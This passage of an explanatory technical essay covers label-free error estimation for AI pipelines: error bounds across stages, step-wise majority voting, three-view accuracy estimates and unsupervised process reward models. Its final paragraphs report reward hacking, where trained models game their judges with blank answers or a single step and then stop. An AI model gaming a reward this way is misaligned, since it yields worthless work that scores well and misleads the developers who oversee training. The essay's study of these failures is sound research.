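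$R_2$ is the downstream stage's error on correct input, $R$ is the pipeline's actual error, and $\Delta R_1$ is the change that the upstream error makes. It follows that $R \le \Delta R_1 + R_2$. If $Q_{1-c}$ is the level that a share $1-c$ of the calibration values stay below, the interval

$$\hat\mu_2(\hat x) \pm \left[Q_{1-c}(\Delta R_1) + Q_{1-d}(R_2)\right]$$

contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-c-d$.

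Suppose a patient's correct dose is 60 mg. The downstream stage would compute 58 mg from the patient's true weight but computes 66 mg from an estimated weight. Then $R_2 = 2$ and $\Delta R_1 = 4$, so most of the 6 mg error comes from upstream. The split can mislead for individual patients. If the estimated weight had led to 62 mg, $\Delta R_1$ would be zero even though the bad estimate moved the dose by 4 mg, because the two stages' errors would partly cancel.

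The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and after a shift they no longer do. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose cautious intervals, recalculate them from recent cases, and give no interval when no setting passes the method's tests. They tried the method on forecasts of American used-car prices, which rose steeply after the pandemic disrupted supply chains in 2020. Their intervals kept up with the change better than those of three other methods and were on average 3% to 21% wider. When a shift affected the whole pipeline instead of one stage, all the methods performed about equally.

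A price forecaster keeps getting new labels because the true price eventually becomes known, but in the clinic nobody routinely goes back to transcribe what each doctor said.

### Agreement as evidence

Repeated attempts can partly replace labels. Suppose two recognisers choose between "fifteen" and "fifty", and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 81 cases out of 82. If they always made the same mistakes, they would always agree and still be right only 90% of the time. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the errors are independent.

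With language models, the usual version of this idea is *self-consistency*, a majority vote over complete answers, which Zuo and colleagues used as a training reward. On a long task, few complete attempts may be right, so the correct answer may get few votes. Voting on each step avoids this problem.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to choose each move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini. The prompt contained a general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until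 one was $k$ votes ahead of all others.

### The chance of a right choice

Suppose a step has only two possible answers, and each vote is independently right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$. A sequence in which the right answer wins by $k$ votes after $m$ wrong votes contains $m+k$ right votes, so its probability is $p^{m+k}q^m$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^m q^{m+k}$. The first probability is $(p/q)^k$ times the second.

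Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the totals. One answer or the other eventually wins, so the two totals add up to 1, and

$$P(\text{right choice}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless run. The table shows the results for $p = 0.99$.

| Lead required, $k$ | Wrong choices | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
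|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

One extra vote per step raises the chance of success from about a third to near certainty. More generally, the required lead in votes grows only logarithmically with the length of the task. But this depends on voting after every move. If each call produced 1,000 moves and the votes compared whole blocks, most attempts would contain a mistake, and reaching the same lead would take about 23,000 times as much computation.

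The actual run used $k = 3$ and finished without an error. For answers of ordinary length, the model made about one mistake per 1,000 moves. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run. One successful run is consistent with that figure but isn't enough to confirm it.

The voting used no correct answers, but Meyerson and colleagues chose the model and the value of $k$ by measuring error rates on sample moves whose correct answers they could compute. They also supplied the strategy, so the run tests a model's ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. Votes were easy to count because two right answers matched exactly, which would seldom be true of two good paragraphs.

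### When voting makes things worse

By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when $p$ is below 0.5. At $p = 0.4$, accuracy falls from 40% for a single answer to 31% with $k = 2$, 23% with $k = 3$ and 16% with $k = 4$. Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, and does so more reliably when the required lead $k$ is larger.

For familiar inputs, the most frequent answer is usually the right one, because training made it so. An unfamiliar input can change which answer comes first. The recogniser might write "fifteen" in 99% of attempts for a doctor with a familiar accent and in 40% for one with a new accent. A vote would then make the system better for the first doctor and worse for the second. (With more than two options, a right answer at 40% can still win if the wrong votes are scattered, but "fifty" is the only serious rival here.)

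An average accuracy hides failures on unfamiliar recordings. If 98% of recordings have $p = 0.999$ and an unfamiliar 2% have $p = 0.4$, the average is 98.7%. Putting that average into the formula with $k = 3$ predicts one wrong choice in about 440,000 recordings. The actual rate is one in 65, and almost all the wrong choices come from the unfamiliar 2%.

The number of votes a step takes gives some warning that it may be bad. With $k = 3$, a step with $p = 0.99$ takes about three votes on average and one with $p = 0.4$ takes about eight, so a system could refer steps that take many votes to a person. But a step that the model gets wrong 99% of the time also takes about three votes, so this check would miss it.

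Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of shared errors even in their uniform puzzle. Before the full run, they tested the model twice on each of 10,000 random moves, and it got none wrong both times. Because errors were so rare, that test could easily miss a few unusually difficult moves among a million. If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When they counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more such moves. One move took 18 rounds to settle.

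To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%, apparently because the model had become confused in its reasoning. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors but hardly changed the average error rate. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt between votes. Neither measure helps if the input causes the errors, as when ten attempts to transcribe one recording all work from the same vowels.

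In a pipeline, voting within a later stage also can't reveal an earlier stage's mistake unless the system rechecks the original input. If an earlier stage wrongly outputs "fifty milligrams", the extractor could process that text a hundred times and return 50 every time.

### Estimating error from three views

Disagreement can also show how accurate a system is. In 2016, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed how to estimate a model's error on unlabelled data, even data very different from its training set. They assumed that the input has three parts, or *views*, which are independent given the correct answer. Their method works for many kinds of answers and loss functions, but a case with two possible answers is enough to show the idea.

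Three classifiers each read one view. Classifier $v$ has accuracy $a_v$, the same for both answers, and $b_v = 2a_v - 1$ measures its advantage over guessing. Let $m_{uv}$ be the share of inputs on which classifiers $u$ and $v$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, then

$$m_{12} = b_1b_2, \qquad m_{13} = b_1b_3, \qquad m_{23} = b_2b_3$$

Anyone can measure the left-hand sides without labels. Two classifiers would give one equation with two unknowns, but three give three equations with three unknowns, and

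$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of inputs, the values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $b_1 = 0.8$, so the first classifier is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so someone must already know that the classifiers do better than guessing. On unfamiliar inputs they may not, just as a vote may produce the wrong answer. The method also estimates only average accuracy, so it could show the clinic that its recogniser had deteriorated, but not that a particular dose was wrong.

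### Do chained stages count as separate views?

The three stages of a pipeline are a poor choice for the three classifiers because they badly violate the independence assumption. Suppose the clinic's recogniser chooses the right dose out of two 70% of the time. The extractor passes on the dose it receives 95% of the time and otherwise switches to the other, and the checker does the same with the extractor's output. Neighbouring stages then agree 95% of the time, and the first and last agree 90.5% of the time. The formula gives the following estimates.

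| Stage | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 70% | 95% |
| Extractor | 68% | 100% |
| Checker | 66% | 95% |

The recogniser's accuracy has no effect on the estimates. The formula has instead measured how faithfully later stages copy earlier ones.

Re-grounding reduces the copying, but the models still share an input. Suppose three models all take the recording as input, and an accent misleads all three on 20% of recordings. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their true accuracy is 72%, but the estimate is 92%. Without the accent, the estimate would be 90%, so the shared errors raise it slightly.

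Views from different sources come closer to meeting the assumption that their errors are unrelated. A spoken order, a handwritten one and the patient's previous prescriptions can all be wrong, but an accent affects only the spoken order. The errors may still be related, since a hurried doctor may both mumble and scribble. The previous prescriptions also mislead if the doctor is changing a long-standing dose.

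### A judge trained without labels

A *process reward model* reads a solution and rates each step as correct or wrong. Developers usually train such models on steps that people have marked, as with Scout, the verifier for agent runs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one for mathematics without marked steps or known final answers. They started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model whose training had not included marked steps either.

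Their method turns the language model's own probabilities into a score for any proposed position of the first error. They insert a plus sign after each step before that position and a minus sign after the step itself. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

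If the proposal is that the solution contains no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. For example, suppose the probabilities of a plus after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The proposal that step 2 is the first mistake gets 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The other proposals get 10% for step 1, 11% for step 3, and 16% for no mistake.

The language model's scores are mediocre when it scores one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore place about 13 solutions one after another in a single prompt, each with its proposed signs, and average their scores. The earlier solutions and their signs work like examples, so they affect the model's probabilities for later solutions. A set of proposed signs scores well if the signs are consistent with one another and individually plausible.

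The joint score can be misleadingly high if every solution is marked correct throughout or wrong at its first step, because that pattern is consistent and easy to continue. The researchers therefore added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the batch falls into these two groups. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adapted copy of the same language model to propose error positions with high joint scores. After training, this copy rates each solution separately.

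### How well does it find the first error?

Gadetsky and colleagues tested the trained model on ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first error. The table compares the trained model with the original language model judging one solution at a time. The last row shows results on the dataset that supplied the unlabelled training solutions.

| Problems | First error found, before | First error found, after | Correct solutions accepted, before | Correct solutions accepted, after |
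|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 44% | 75% | 89% |
| MATH | 33% | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 35% | 46% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| PRM800K | 25% | 33% | 57% | 65% |

The largest gain, 15 points, was on flawed solutions to the hardest problems, those from Omni-MATH. On these problems, the trained judge still missed the first error in two-thirds of flawed solutions and reported errors in more than half of the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors.

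In another test, the unsupervised process reward model did as well as supervised ones at choosing one of eight answers that a language model wrote for each problem. Averaged over three benchmarks, its picks were right 60.1% of the time. A model trained on the same solutions with human labels scored 60.0%, and eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. At least one of the eight answers was right for 69.1% of problems, so every model fell about nine points short of the maximum. The test may be too coarse to distinguish the ten models, since they all scored within a point of one another. As with Scout, picking good answers is only indirect evidence that a model can locate errors.

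The unsupervised judge's advantage over majority voting depended on which model wrote the answers. With 256 attempts per problem, using the judge to guide and select Llama-3.2-1B's solutions beat voting by 6.9 points. For larger models, voting was a strong competitor.

Developers who know the final answers can label each solution as right or wrong instead of labelling every step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use such labels to train a process reward model on the rule that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. In their early trials, rating each solution by its worst-rated step alone taught the model to judge only at the final step, where the whole solution is visible. They therefore use a weighted average in which every step counts but worse-rated steps count for more. To use this method, the clinic would still need to know the correct dose.

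### Unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar solutions

The unsupervised judge found 44% of first errors in GSM8K, which consists of school problems, and 34% in Omni-MATH, which consists of competition problems. Difficulty evidently matters at least as much as familiarity, since the judge found only 33% in PRM800K, the data it had trained on. All the tests are in mathematics, where a language model has read a great deal about what counts as a valid step, so they provide little evidence about medicine or software.

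Using the judge as a reward was a harder test of how it handles unfamiliar input. A language model in training changes its answers to get higher ratings, and may drift towards answers unlike any the judge has learned to rate. This self-induced shift can end with high ratings for worthless answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on ratings from the supervised judge, it collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. With the unsupervised judge's ratings, it completed its training and slightly outperformed a version rewarded for correct final answers.

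With the more general Qwen2.5-7B, both judges eventually failed. Under the supervised judge, the model began giving blank or nearly blank answers after about 30 rounds. Under the unsupervised judge, it lasted about 100 rounds before it learned to write one sensible step and stop. That step often contained no mistake, so a judge that checks only for wrong steps did not penalize the answer.
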